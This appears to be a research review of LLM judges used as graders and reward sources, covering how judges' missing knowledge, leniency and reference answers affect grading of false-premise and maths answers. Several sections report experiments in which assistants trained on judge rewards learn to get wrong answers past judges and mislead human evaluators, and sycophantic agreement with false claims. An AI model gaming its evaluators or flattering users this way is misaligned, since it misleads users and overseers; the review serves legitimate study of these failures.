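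In the raw results of both studies, the judge's F1 score is much lower on questions it had not answered correctly, but the studies differ on what this drop means. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash had an F1 score of 0.91 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.35 on the rest. Krumdick and colleagues report similar scores of 0.83 and 0.34 for GPT-4o when it graded single answers without a reference.

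F1 combines precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, with recall, the share of right answers that the judge accepts:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A judge's F1 score depends heavily on how many of the answers are right. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, whatever the question. If 80 of 100 answers are right, its F1 is 0.84. If only 20 are right, its F1 is 0.47, although its acceptance rates haven't changed. Most of the weaker models probably also fail the questions that the judge can't answer correctly, so F1 would fall on those questions even if the judge's own knowledge made no difference to its grading.

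Lin and colleagues are right that this inflates the difference. It affects kappa much less, which in the same example would fall only from 0.35 to 0.26. Llama's kappa in the table above fell from 0.61 to 0.13. The mix of answers is unlikely to explain a drop that large, and it can't explain why kappa recovered once the judge had a reference.

When separating right answers from wrong ones, judges also accepted too many. The judge–truth gap, the share of answers a judge accepts minus the share that are correct, ranged from 11 to 22 percentage points on MMLU-Pro. It ranged from 1 to 7 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that are easy for these models.

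Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Medium 3 were also lenient toward wrong answers to MMLU-Pro questions that they had answered correctly themselves, grading only about 60% of those answers correctly. A judge could choose the right option and then also accept a different one when shown another model's reasoning for it. A few of the judges' own right answers were no doubt lucky guesses, but with up to ten options there can't have been many, so the judges again failed to use knowledge they had.

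To compare the two abilities question by question, Lin and colleagues recorded whether the judge answered correctly (*G*), whether it graded correctly (*J*) and whether the answer it was grading was right (*A*), each as 1 or 0. They then computed the partial correlation between *G* and *J*, which removes the linear effect of *A*:

r(GJ|A) = (r(GJ) − r(GA) · r(JA)) / √[(1 − r(GA)²)(1 − r(JA)²)]

Across 33 combinations of judge and dataset, the result was below 0.3 in 25 cases, which the researchers call weak, and never above 0.5.

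But the correlation between solving a question and grading it correctly can be weak even when error rates differ greatly. For example, a judge might solve half the questions, and grade correctly 90% of the time on those and 70% on the others. The correlation would be 0.25, yet the judge would make three times as many errors on the questions it can't solve.

Averaging a judge's accuracy over right and wrong answers may also hide some of the effect of its knowledge. A judge that accepts nearly every answer will be correct about the right ones whether or not it knows the subject. Its knowledge can only make a difference on wrong answers, which are the ones that matter for false-premise agreement, and the average understates that difference.

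On this reading, the two studies are consistent. Judges graded badly when they could not answer the question and were not given the answer. When they could answer it, they graded better but still accepted many wrong answers. Being able to answer is closer to necessary for good grading than sufficient.

A judge that accepts anything it can't assess will give full marks both to an assistant that agrees with an unfamiliar false claim and to one that corrects it, so training on its scores pushes the assistant in neither direction. Training pushes toward agreement when the judge mistakenly believes the claim, or when something other than truth decides between the answers. In Sharma and colleagues' experiment, persuasive writing could have that effect.

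### Where judging is easier than answering

The idea that spotting an error is easier than finding the answer comes largely from mathematics, where checking a proof can take far less skill than discovering it. In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tested how far this holds for judges. They had GPT-4o answer difficult questions with known answers several times each. They kept only the questions it answered both correctly and incorrectly, and paired one correct answer with one incorrect answer for each. Because the same model wrote both, a judge could not rely much on differences in style.

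The benchmark has 350 such pairs. Each judge saw every pair twice, with the order swapped, and a judge whose choice changed got no credit for that pair. Tossing a coin each time would therefore score 25%. The researchers also had four models answer the questions directly. For three of these models, the table gives the percentage of questions solved, then the percentage of pairs judged correctly.

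| Model | Knowledge: solved / judged | Maths: solved / judged | Coding: solved / judged | All questions: solved / judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49 / 51 | 59 / 75 | 74 / 60 | 55 / 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61 / 62 | 61 / 66 | 88 / 64 | 65 / 64 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 / 49 | 38 / 64 | 64 / 26 | 40 / 47 |

The fourth, Llama 3.1 405B, solved 58% and judged 57% correctly overall. Tan and colleagues conclude that the ability to judge is "highly correlated" with the ability to solve. They base this on averages for four models, and a generally stronger model tends to be better at both tasks. Lin and colleagues saw the same trend when they compared models this way. The link became weak only when they looked at individual questions, which Tan and colleagues did not do, so the two findings don't conflict.

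The results also differed widely between fields, which the overall averages don't show. These three models judged maths answers better than they solved the problems, probably because a judge can find an error in the written calculation. They were much better at solving coding problems than at judging the answers.

A user's false claim about a date has more in common with the knowledge questions, which came from MMLU-Pro. On these, GPT-4o and Claude judged only one or two points better than they answered. That is a poor return, because answering meant choosing among up to ten options and judging meant choosing between two. Gemini did gain 16 points from having the two answers in front of it. (GPT-4o's solving score was bound to be middling, since the researchers had picked questions on which it was inconsistent.)

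Letting the judge reason for longer helped much less with knowledge questions than with reasoning puzzles or coding. When OpenAI's o3-mini went from its lowest level of reasoning effort to its highest, its score rose from 69% to 90% on reasoning puzzles and from 83% to 100% on coding, but only from 63% to 68% on knowledge. Maths also gained little, but its score was already 84% at the lowest level. Some of the knowledge questions are in physics or chemistry, where calculation helps, so the gain on pure recall may have been even smaller. Today's judges are much stronger than o3-mini, but they still can't work out a fact such as when a building opened by reasoning, as they can the answer to a puzzle.

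Training on comparisons may well teach a model to make better use of what it knows, so a judge could improve without knowing more. A preference model built on the small Llama 3.1 8B judged 62% of the pairs correctly, compared with 41% for a general-purpose Llama of the same size acting as a judge. Tan and colleagues infer that a specialized judge made from a weak model can grade a stronger one. But part of the gap comes from the scoring. The preference model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect it, and guessing would earn it 50%, compared with 25% for the general-purpose judge. It scored 59% on the knowledge questions and exactly 50% on coding, the same as guessing.

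Judges may have particular trouble with errors they would make themselves. Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly judged 64% of pairs made from GPT-4o's right and wrong answers, but only 45% of pairs made from its own. GPT-4o also did slightly worse on Claude's pairs than on its own (54% against 57%), so Claude's pairs were somewhat harder in general, but that explains little of Claude's 19-point drop.

Krumdick and colleagues similarly found that a judge's false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers it accepts as right, was higher on average for its own answers than for those of other models. They treat this as a bias toward the judge's own work, but missing knowledge would produce the same pattern. A model that believes the tower opened in 1899 will give that date as an assistant and accept it as a judge. Expert references lowered the false-positive rate and narrowed the difference between a judge's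 own answers and those of other models, as one would expect if missing knowledge were part of the cause.

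## What training does with the claims a judge gets wrong

Suppose a developer uses a judge once, to grade a finished assistant on a thousand questions. If the judge wrongly accepts 1899 as the year the Eiffel Tower opened, the assistant may get one point it didn't deserve. This changes its score by a tenth of a percentage point but doesn't affect how it answers users. If the same judge supplies the reward during training, the undeserved point makes the assistant more likely to give that answer again.

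The example with a thousand prompts kept the judge's error rates fixed, but training can change them because a false-positive rate depends on which wrong answers the judge grades. Suppose that when an assistant agrees with the 1899 date, half the time it writes a bare "yes", which the judge rejects, and half the time it writes a paragraph about construction delays, which the judge accepts. The judge's false-positive rate on these answers is 50%. Training makes the bare answer rarer and the paragraph more common, so the rate can climb toward 100% even if the judge stays the same and the assistant is wrong as often as before.

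### The judge–truth gap

Researchers can follow this effect by comparing how many answers the judge accepts with how many are right. Let *a* be the assistant's accuracy, *f* the judge's false-positive rate, and *m* its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts some of the right answers and some of the wrong ones:

share accepted = a · (1 − m) + (1 − a) · f

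Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = (1 − a) · f − a · m

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, uses this identity to derive the largest possible gap, 1 − *a*, which occurs when the judge accepts every wrong answer (*f* = 1) and rejects no right ones (*m* = 0). If an assistant is right 80% of the time, the gap can't exceed 20 percentage points.

This ceiling only restates that a judge can't accept more than 100% of the answers, so an experiment can't falsify it, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. An experiment can test whether training pushes the gap close to the ceiling. Zhou also calculates the ceiling from the accuracy before training, which assumes that training doesn't change accuracy. The ceiling would be higher if training lowered accuracy.

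The gap can also be small when the judge makes many mistakes, because rejected right answers offset accepted wrong ones. In the thousand-prompt example, the assistant that always agreed was right on 900 prompts, and the judge accepted 850 of its 1,000 answers. The gap was therefore minus 5 points, which makes the judge look slightly strict. On the 100 prompts with false claims, the assistant was never right and the judge accepted 40 of its answers, a gap of 40 points. On unfamiliar false claims, the gap was 75 points. Anyone using the gap to look for agreement with false claims has to calculate it separately for the prompts that contain them.

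### Training a model on its own verdicts

Zhou's main experiment used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and the school maths problems of GSM8K. The model acted as both assistant and judge. It wrote four answers to each of 128 training problems, then graded them without access to the correct answer. Where it had accepted one answer to a problem and rejected another, training with DPO made the accepted one more likely and the rejected one less likely. Zhou ran this cycle twice, then compared the model's answers to 1,319 test problems with an answer key that the judge had no access to.

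Averaged over three runs, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were right went from 21% to 20%. The gap between the two shares ended at about 74 points, close to the ceiling of 79.

To find out whether the answers themselves had changed, Zhou had the original, untrained model grade wrong answers from before and after training. On a sample of 128 problems, it accepted 65% of the earlier answers and 89% of the later ones. The wrong answers that passed after training were neatly laid out, but the mathematics was wrong. They were shorter on average than those that had passed before, so the assistant hadn't just learned to pad its answers. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval and kept everything else the same, accuracy rose by about 3 points and the gap hardly changed, so the judge's reward was responsible, not the training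 method.

Zhou had other models grade the same answers to check whether the assistant had just found a quirk of one judge. Most of these models also became much easier to fool. The table gives the results from one of the three runs.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (also the assistant) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
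| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 59% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3 4B, Llama and Gemma, which must all accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel did hardly any better than Llama alone. If the three judges had made their mistakes independently, they would all have accepted about 47% of the wrong answers after training. This run was also the mildest of the three runs, and the panel accepted 65% on average across them. But it had already accepted 44% before training, so much of its failure came from errors the judges shared from the start.

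Using the panel of three judges as the reward didn't help. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, and Qwen3 14B, which had no part in the reward, also accepted more of them (85%, up from 56%). An assistant that learns to satisfy three judges at once seems to also learn how to get wrong answers past a judge it wasn't trained on.

When Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma 3 12B as both assistant and judge, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed about the same in all five.

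### How much of this depends on the set-up

Zhou deliberately made the assistant in the main experiment far worse at maths than it could have been. It had to answer in a short, fixed format with its reasoning mode turned off, which left plenty of room for mistakes. With reasoning on, Qwen3 models got 76 to 88% of problems right, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. A smaller gap is expected given the ceiling, and it doesn't mean the judge had improved much. In one test with reasoning on, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but there were fewer wrong answers to accept.

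A judge without that handicap has just as much room for error when the task is harder. Zhou had Qwen3 1.7B, with reasoning on, write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems and then pick the one it judged best. The experiment involved no training. The gap was 20 points for a single program and 59 points for the one picked from 16, yet the share of programs that passed the hidden tests barely changed, from 27% to 29%. Picking the judge's favourite from a larger pool mostly selected for programs that looked right.

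Qwen3 4B, the judge in the maths experiment, solved 93% of the problems when working alone with its reasoning on. When told to recompute the answer before grading, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers, but it rejected nearly all of them when it had to commit to its own answer first. So most of these errors were on problems the judge could have solved, which is a different failure from not knowing a fact, such as when a building opened.

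Zhou also tested TruthfulQA, which measures common false beliefs, and did not find the effect there. The assistant was already right 89% of the time before training, so its accuracy could rise by at most 11 points. The gap after training was minus 4 points.

This part of Zhou's work is the closest in subject to users' false claims, but it is only mildly reassuring. With so few wrong answers, training had little to amplify. The gap of minus 4 points also doesn't show that the judge recognized the misconceptions. With the assistant at 89% accuracy, a judge that accepted half of the wrong answers and rejected 11% of the right ones would produce the same gap. The assistant might also give more wrong answers if users asserted the misconceptions, which would leave training more to amplify.

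### Whether a better judge holds up

Because Zhou's main experiment used one model as both assistant and judge, it can't show how much the judge's quality matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small assistants, Qwen2.5 0.5B and 1.5B, against separate judges that stayed fixed. The experiment covered 12 pairings of assistant and judge, with two to four runs each. It again used GSM8K, with the GRPO algorithm. The judge saw a problem and a solution and answered yes or no to whether the final answer was correct, without writing out any reasoning.

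The largest accuracy gain for any pairing at any stage of training was 3.7 points on 200 held-out problems, roughly the size of the sampling error. Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded it.

The judge's reward does not always explain the flat accuracy. Wang also trained both assistants with a reward for correct answers. The 1.5B assistant gained 5.4 points of accuracy, so the judge's reward had limited its accuracy. The 0.5B assistant gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from no gain, so the training recipe may have been too weak to teach it much.

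A developer watching the training logs could easily have missed all this, because accuracy on the practice problems rose during training in 11 of the 12 pairings, in one case from about 23% to 47%. In training, the assistant picks its words partly at random to produce a variety of answers. In the four pairings that Wang checked, accuracy rose mostly because the assistant more often gave the answer that was already its most likely one. Its accuracy when it always gave that answer hardly changed.

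The judges varied a great deal in how far the assistant could exploit them. Wang measured each judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgment gives 1. These are the results for the 0.5B assistant, which started at 33% accuracy:

| Judge | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted: before → late in training | Assistant's accuracy at step 150 |
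|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 30% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 11% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 9% |

Training with weak judges made the assistant worse. With OLMo 2 1B as the judge, the assistant went from solving a third of the problems to solving almost none, while the judge came to accept nearly everything. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the assistant's accuracy reached about 98 points, far above the 67 possible if accuracy had stayed at its starting level. Zhou's assumption that accuracy stays constant doesn't hold for a judge this poor.

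To compare the pairings, Wang calculated how much of the available room each assistant used up:

depth = (f − f₀) / (1 − f₀)

where *f₀* is the judge's false-positive rate before training and *f* its rate late in training. For the 0.5B assistant and Qwen2.5 7B, the rise from 16% to 47% gives a depth of 0.37. Across all 12 pairings, the correlation between AUC and depth was −0.69, so better judges gave way less. The 95% interval runs from −0.94 to −0.14. That is probably too narrow, because the pairings share judges and assistants and so aren't independent.

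Even the best judge, Qwen2.5 7B, accepted some plain mistakes. In one problem, three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The assistant worked out each number correctly but gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted it. Wang examined 220 accepted answers that were marked as wrong. Most of them (127) used the wrong method, such as leaving out a step, while 54 contained a miscalculation. Most of the rest misread the problem.

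### The judge's own skill, or its lead over the assistant

A judge might resist exploitation because it is good at judging, or because it is better than the assistant it judges. The difference matters to a developer because a judge that relies on skill alone will keep working as assistants improve, while one that relies on being better than the assistant will become easier to exploit.

Wang's experiment can't settle the question, mainly because it had only two assistants. Wang measured the lead by putting the judge's AUC and the assistant's starting accuracy on a common scale, then subtracting the accuracy from the AUC. Among pairings with the same assistant, the accuracy is always the same, so ranking the judges by lead gives the same order as ranking them by AUC. Only the comparison between the two assistants can separate the explanations, and 12 pairings were too few for that. A judge's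 AUC also depends on which assistant's answers it is grading. Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 0.74 on the smaller assistant's answers and 0.68 on the larger one's.

One comparison that Wang planned in advance counts against the idea that a judge's lead over the assistant determines how soon the judge gives way. Qwen2.5 3B had a larger lead over the 0.5B assistant than Qwen2.5 7B had over the 1.5B assistant, so the 3B judge should have held out at least as long. Instead, it gave way about 3.5 times sooner, and to a greater extent.

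Only one of Wang's judges was smaller than its assistant, and it solved about as many problems as the assistant, so we can learn little from these results about judges that are clearly weaker than their assistants. Kenton and colleagues, whose 2026 experiments Wang cites, found that exploitation got worse with such judges.

### People as judges

An earlier experiment found a similar effect with human evaluators. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one small model to answer questions about long stories and another to write programs. Before and after training, they asked people to judge whether the models' answers were right, allowing three minutes per story question and ten per program.

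Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but people accepted many more of their wrong answers. On the story questions, the evaluators' false-positive rate rose from 41% to 65% when the reward came from a model built to imitate human verdicts on this task, and from 47% to 70% when it came from a general preference model. On the programming problems, it rose from 30% to 48%. The programming reward checked only whether a program passed the two simplest tests, because the evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. After training, wrong programs often passed every test an evaluator wrote.

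Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found a serious problem with the story task (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The judge that supplied the reward was given the question, the two possible answers and the assistant's argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding good but not for being true to the text. The assistant received only the start of the story, which in about 87% of cases didn't contain enough to settle the question. According to the post, the original researchers regard the limited information as part of the design, since real evaluators also have incomplete information.

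Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, but not the human study, with the general preference model. They gave the full story to both the judge and the assistant, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and prompted the assistant to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so the assistant needed the story to learn. Even without the story, accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, a difference from the original result that the new model or the reasoning prompt may explain.

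This criticism weakens the study as evidence about ordinary training, where a developer would normally let the judge read the text. It also makes the study more relevant to false premises, because a judge that hasn't read the story is in much the same position as one that has no information about the politician whose party the user gets wrong. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from informing the judge, because the assistant got the story at the same time.

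### Training on users' false claims

None of these experiments trained an assistant on prompts in which a user states something false. The closest evidence comes from *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which added a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", to questions from TruthfulQA and a trivia collection. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public preference models scored them all.

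On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then had an assistant write several replies to each prompt and kept the one that the preference model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had scored better and less common on the others. Selection can therefore amplify a small bias towards agreement, but only on the prompts where the judge has that bias.

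They also derive how much agreement should change in an idealized version of training. Let *p* be the probability that the assistant agrees with a given false claim before training. Training gives each reply a weight that grows exponentially with its reward. If *W₁* is the average weight of the agreeing replies and *W₀* that of the correcting ones, then

change in agreement = p · (1 − p) · (W₁ − W₀) / (p · W₁ + (1 − p) · W₀)

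If the assistant agrees 30% of the time and agreeing replies carry twice the weight of corrections, agreement rises to 46%. If it never agrees, training has no agreement to reinforce. Because the weights grow exponentially with the judge's score, a few agreeing replies with very high scores can outweigh many good corrections when training strongly favors high scores. Training can then increase persuasive agreement even on a claim where the judge usually scores the correction higher.

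Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from models that had only learned to predict text to finished assistants. At the earliest stage, every model already deferred to claims in the prompt. The tendency to drop an answer because the user objects was largely absent at that stage but present in every model after further training. So a judge that rewards agreement with a false claim usually strengthens an existing tendency, and training with a perfect judge would still have to remove it.

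Shapira and colleagues did not test whether the preference models had learned the right answers, so missing knowledge may explain only some of the 30 to 40%. They suggest that the human comparisons behind such models may favour agreement because raters like supportive replies or share the user's misconception. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement only on prompts where the user is wrong, which requires someone to identify those prompts.

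The maths experiments are a poor guide to how often any of this happens with users' false claims. They used small models, and the judge in Zhou's main experiment could have solved most of the problems it misjudged. The assistants also had to come up with convincing mistakes themselves, whereas a user's false claim provides one. That difference should make the judge's error easier to exploit. But a way of writing that fooled the judge on one maths problem could fool it on the next, and separate factual misconceptions may have less in common.

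The warning about judges that seem good enough at the start still applies here. The example with a thousand prompts assumed that the judge recognized 95% of false claims on familiar topics, but that figure could fall as training favours more persuasive ways of agreeing. Wang's results suggest that it would fall less for a better judge, at least on average.

No published study appears to have trained an assistant on false-premise prompts while varying what the judge knows. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) reports a partly similar experiment, in which a user proposes an answer to a one-digit addition problem and the assistant has to say whether it is correct. The assistant always gets 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer, while the reward for accepting one varies during training from 0.5 to 1.5 points. When that reward is above 1 point, the assistant scores higher by agreeing with the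 mistake than by rejecting it. This varies how much the evaluator favours agreement but not what it knows, since the reward is always calculated from the true sum. To isolate the effect of the judge's ignorance, researchers would have to train the same assistant twice on the same false claims, using the same judge each time but giving it the facts in only one of the runs.

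## Giving the judge the right answer

If a judge wrongly dates the Eiffel Tower's opening to 1899, a developer can add a note to its prompt with the correct year, 1889. The judge can then check the assistant's reply against the note without having to recall the date itself.

A judge given a correct note about the user's claim can recognize that the claim is false without already knowing the answer. It can still fail to penalize agreement if it compares the response with the note incorrectly or trusts its own memory over the note. A note may also be wrong.

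### How much a reference answer helps

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *VerifyBench*, tested 12 judges with and without reference answers. They gathered reasoning problems from 41 sources, more than half of them in mathematics, and kept one right and one wrong reply to each of 1,000 questions. At least two people had marked every reply. A judge that guessed would score 50%. These are the results for six of the judges:

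| Judge | Correct verdicts with a reference | Correct verdicts without one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B | 93.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 95.8% | 78.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 92.0% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 44.2% | 44.5% |

The largest Qwen judge did only six points better than one with about a sixtieth of its parameters when neither had references. Once the small judge was given references, it beat every judge that lacked them. References may help more with facts such as dates than with maths problems, which a judge can often work out on its own. Krumdick and colleagues' expert references, for instance, helped GPT-4o most on the questions it had got wrong.

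Comparing an answer with a reference takes some skill too, and Llama 3.2 1B gained nothing from the references. Stronger judges often rejected answers that meant the same thing as the reference but were written differently, such as lists of values in another order or formulas that the assistant hadn't simplified. Among short text answers, GPT-4o gave the correct verdict 93% of the time when the answer was a specific string, but 85% when it had to compare meanings. An assistant can word its correction of a user's false claim in many ways, so a judge of false premises will mostly be comparing meanings.

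Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 replies on which five models had split three to two. People marked 709 of these replies as wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 71%. GPT-4o scored 73% with the references, and the best judges scored 88%. The researchers attribute the high share of wrong replies to larger models' tendency to accept wrong answers, so even with a reference, a judge can still be too lenient.

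Yan and colleagues trained a small model on maths problems with reference answers. The model clearly improved when the judge providing rewards had done well on their test, but rewards from weaker judges could leave it worse than before.

### What a reference answer leaves out

A reference answer covers the question the user asked, but the user's mistake may be elsewhere in the message. Suppose a user writes, "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1899. Whose company built it?" The reference answer, "Gustave Eiffel's company", is correct but doesn't include the opening date, so an assistant can match it without correcting the false premise.

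A premise label fills this gap by marking the user's claim as true or false for the judge. It can be just "false" or also include the correct fact. The table shows which replies a judge would accept if it relied only on the label it had.

| Assistant's reply | Reference answer only | Label: "The 1899 date is false" | Reference answer and label: "False, it opened in 1889" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gustave Eiffel's company built it for the 1899 opening." | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
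| "Gustave Eiffel's company, but the tower opened in 1887." | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| "It opened in 1889, and Thomas Edison's company built it." | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |
| "Gustave Eiffel's company, but the tower opened in 1889." | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the judge with both notes gets all four right. If the user had just asked whether the tower opened in 1899, the reference answer "No, in 1889" would have served as both notes.

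True claims need labels too, because an assistant trained only on false claims could get a perfect score by contradicting every user. The judge also needs labels for contested and uncheckable claims, so that it doesn't require a correction for them.

### Where the labels come from

Researchers can look for false premises in real questions or write their own. For CREPE, annotators read questions from Reddit, used a highly rated reply to help them spot any false presupposition, and wrote down the presupposition with its correction. For BrokenMath, which tests whether models will "prove" false theorems, a model altered competition problems into false statements, and experts refined the results.

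Altering a true statement takes less work than finding a mistake, because the builder already has the correct answer. But the altered statement may not work as a false claim, so somebody has to check it. For *Why LLMs Give In*, a model wrote a plausible false claim to contradict each of 500 medical answers from US National Institutes of Health websites. A licensed physician checked the claims, and the researchers replaced seven questions that failed.

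That study's judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed closely with people on a sample of 480 trials (a kappa of 0.87). When the user's first message contains a false claim, the judge checks for agreement only if the reply's answer is wrong. This rule makes sense here because the claim contradicts the correct answer, and a reply can hardly endorse both. It would be a poor rule for the question about Eiffel's company, where the reply that repeats 1899 also names the right builder.

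Baez and colleagues put the correction into the conversation instead. GPT-5-mini wrote a user's false claim and an assistant's reply correcting it, and then the user objected with a stock phrase. The model under study wrote the next reply, and GPT-5 labelled the whole conversation. GPT-5 could read the earlier correction, so it didn't need to know the fact to tell when the model backed down. A person labelled 100 examples, a mix of factual and opinion cases, and agreed with GPT-5 on 88. The method depends on GPT-5-mini's corrections being right, though. If GPT-5-mini "corrected" a true claim, a later reply that correctly sided with the user would look sycophantic.

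A judge can also be prompted to check only whether the answer accepts the premise, not whether the premise is true. This works when the people who built the set have already established that every premise in it is false. On a mixture of true and false claims, this check would only measure agreement.

### A grader that labels the claims itself

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader rates the truth of a claim separately from the assistant's response to it. It gives each claim one of seven validity labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, and unverifiable. It also rates the response on a seven-step scale that runs from a strong challenge, through clarifying questions, neutrality and omission, to explicit validation. Fixed rules then combine the label and the rating into a verdict.

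The scale lets the grader catch agreement that the assistant never states. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how vaccines cause autism, and the reply mentions "various theories" and calls the science complex and still debated. The researchers count this as implicit agreement because the reply treats a settled question as open, even though it doesn't endorse the claim. The grader can also flag an assistant that drafts a document or plan based on a false assumption without pointing it out.

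The researchers compared the grader's verdicts with people's in two tests. In one, three of them judged whether each of 299 replies contained inappropriate agreement, and the grader matched the majority on 275 (92.0%). The grader flagged every reply that the majority had flagged, but it also flagged 24 that the majority had passed, or 14% of those passed. If its verdicts were used as a reward, they would penalize a fair number of good answers.

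The other test used 99 new examples with labels that five experts had settled through discussion. The grader agreed with the experts on 92 (92.9%). It had to produce its own validity labels, so the score covers the whole process, including the judgment of whether the user was right. But the published examples involve matters such as vaccines or borrowing $50,000 to buy cryptocurrency, which a large model probably knows about. High agreement on such cases is weak evidence that the grader can judge claims about obscure facts. It also can't reveal a misconception that the grader and the experts share.

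Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the grader on two very different kinds of data. One was their own test set of 3,298 user messages, for which Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both the messages and their validity labels. The automated checks that the researchers describe tested how the labels were distributed, not whether they were correct. In one message, a student claims that colleges with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The label is "invalid", but the accompanying note describes the statistic as "unsupported", which is a separate category in the grader's scheme and wasn't among the four labels used in the test set. None of the messages contains a valid claim, so the set can't be used to test whether an assistant contradicts users who are right.

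The other data, about 42,000 examples from three collections of human preferences, had no validity labels. The default grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, seems to have supplied them itself. The paper describes the claims as "extracted by the grader", and in its account of the test with 99 examples, the grader judges validity before looking at the response.

If Gemini doesn't detect that a user's claim is false, it labels the claim valid and counts agreement with it as appropriate. In Chatbot Arena and the Anthropic comparisons, people preferred agreement with valid factual claims by about 14 percentage points, and in the third collection, Community Alignment, by only 4. But "valid" here apparently means labeled valid by Gemini, so some of this preference may be for agreement with false claims that it missed.

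Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models regrade many of the same examples from two of the collections. The three graders flagged inappropriate agreement in 42%, 32% and 31% of the same responses, and the kappa between any two of them was only 0.39 to 0.52. They may have disagreed about the facts or about how to read the responses, and these figures can't show which. All three graders found that people preferred slightly more agreeable answers overall, but three models could share a misconception.

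### When the judge disagrees with the reference

Giving the judge the right answer helps only if the judge grades by it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference* by replacing correct reference answers with false ones. They told 13 judges to grade by the reference and counted a verdict as correct if it followed the reference, even if the reference was false.

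In the harshest version, the false reference was an answer of the same type taken at random from another question. For a question about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the reference became Bing Russell instead of Shere Khan. The table gives the results for four judges on SciQ, a set of science questions.

| Judge | Verdicts that followed a true reference | Verdicts that followed a random false reference | Replies matching the false reference that the judge accepted |
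|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% |

GPT-4o's 49.8% came from rejecting nearly every reply rather than from guessing. The judge rejected most replies that contradicted the false reference, as instructed, but it also rejected most replies that matched it. When GPT-5 wrote more plausible false references, such as that Iceland is made of glaciers instead of volcanoes, GPT-4o followed them in 77.1% of its verdicts.

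An explicit instruction to ignore outside knowledge helped somewhat, cutting GPT-4o's drop on SciQ with random references from 49 percentage points to 34. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66 points, because the reasoning could lead it to reject the reference as wrong. Models trained to reason did much better. The reasoning version of Qwen3 30B fell only from 99.0% to 85.2%.

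In these tests the reference was false and the judge usually had good reason to doubt it. A judge that believes a user's false claim is in the opposite position, because its belief is false and the reference is true. Lee and colleagues have a version that includes this case. They picked questions where the judge's own answer differed from the true reference. The judge then graded replies once with the true reference and once with its own answer as the reference. For a judge that believes the tower opened in 1899, the reference would say 1889 the first time and 1899 the second. The result is the difference between the two:

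gap = accuracy with the true reference − accuracy with the judge's own answer as the reference

The researchers plot the gap only for NQ-Open, a set of questions people had typed into Google, and there it was close to zero. The judges followed a true reference that contradicted them about as well as one that agreed with them. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to make up for a judge's ignorance by giving it the right answer.

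Equal scores could both be low, and the paper reports only the gap between them, but its other figures make low scores unlikely. GPT-5's own answer differed from the reference on 351 of the 1,000 NQ-Open questions, but when given true references it rejected at most five of the 1,000 correct replies. Even if all five were replies to those 351 questions, it accepted over 98% of the correct replies to them. The same calculation for GPT-4o gives at least 83%.

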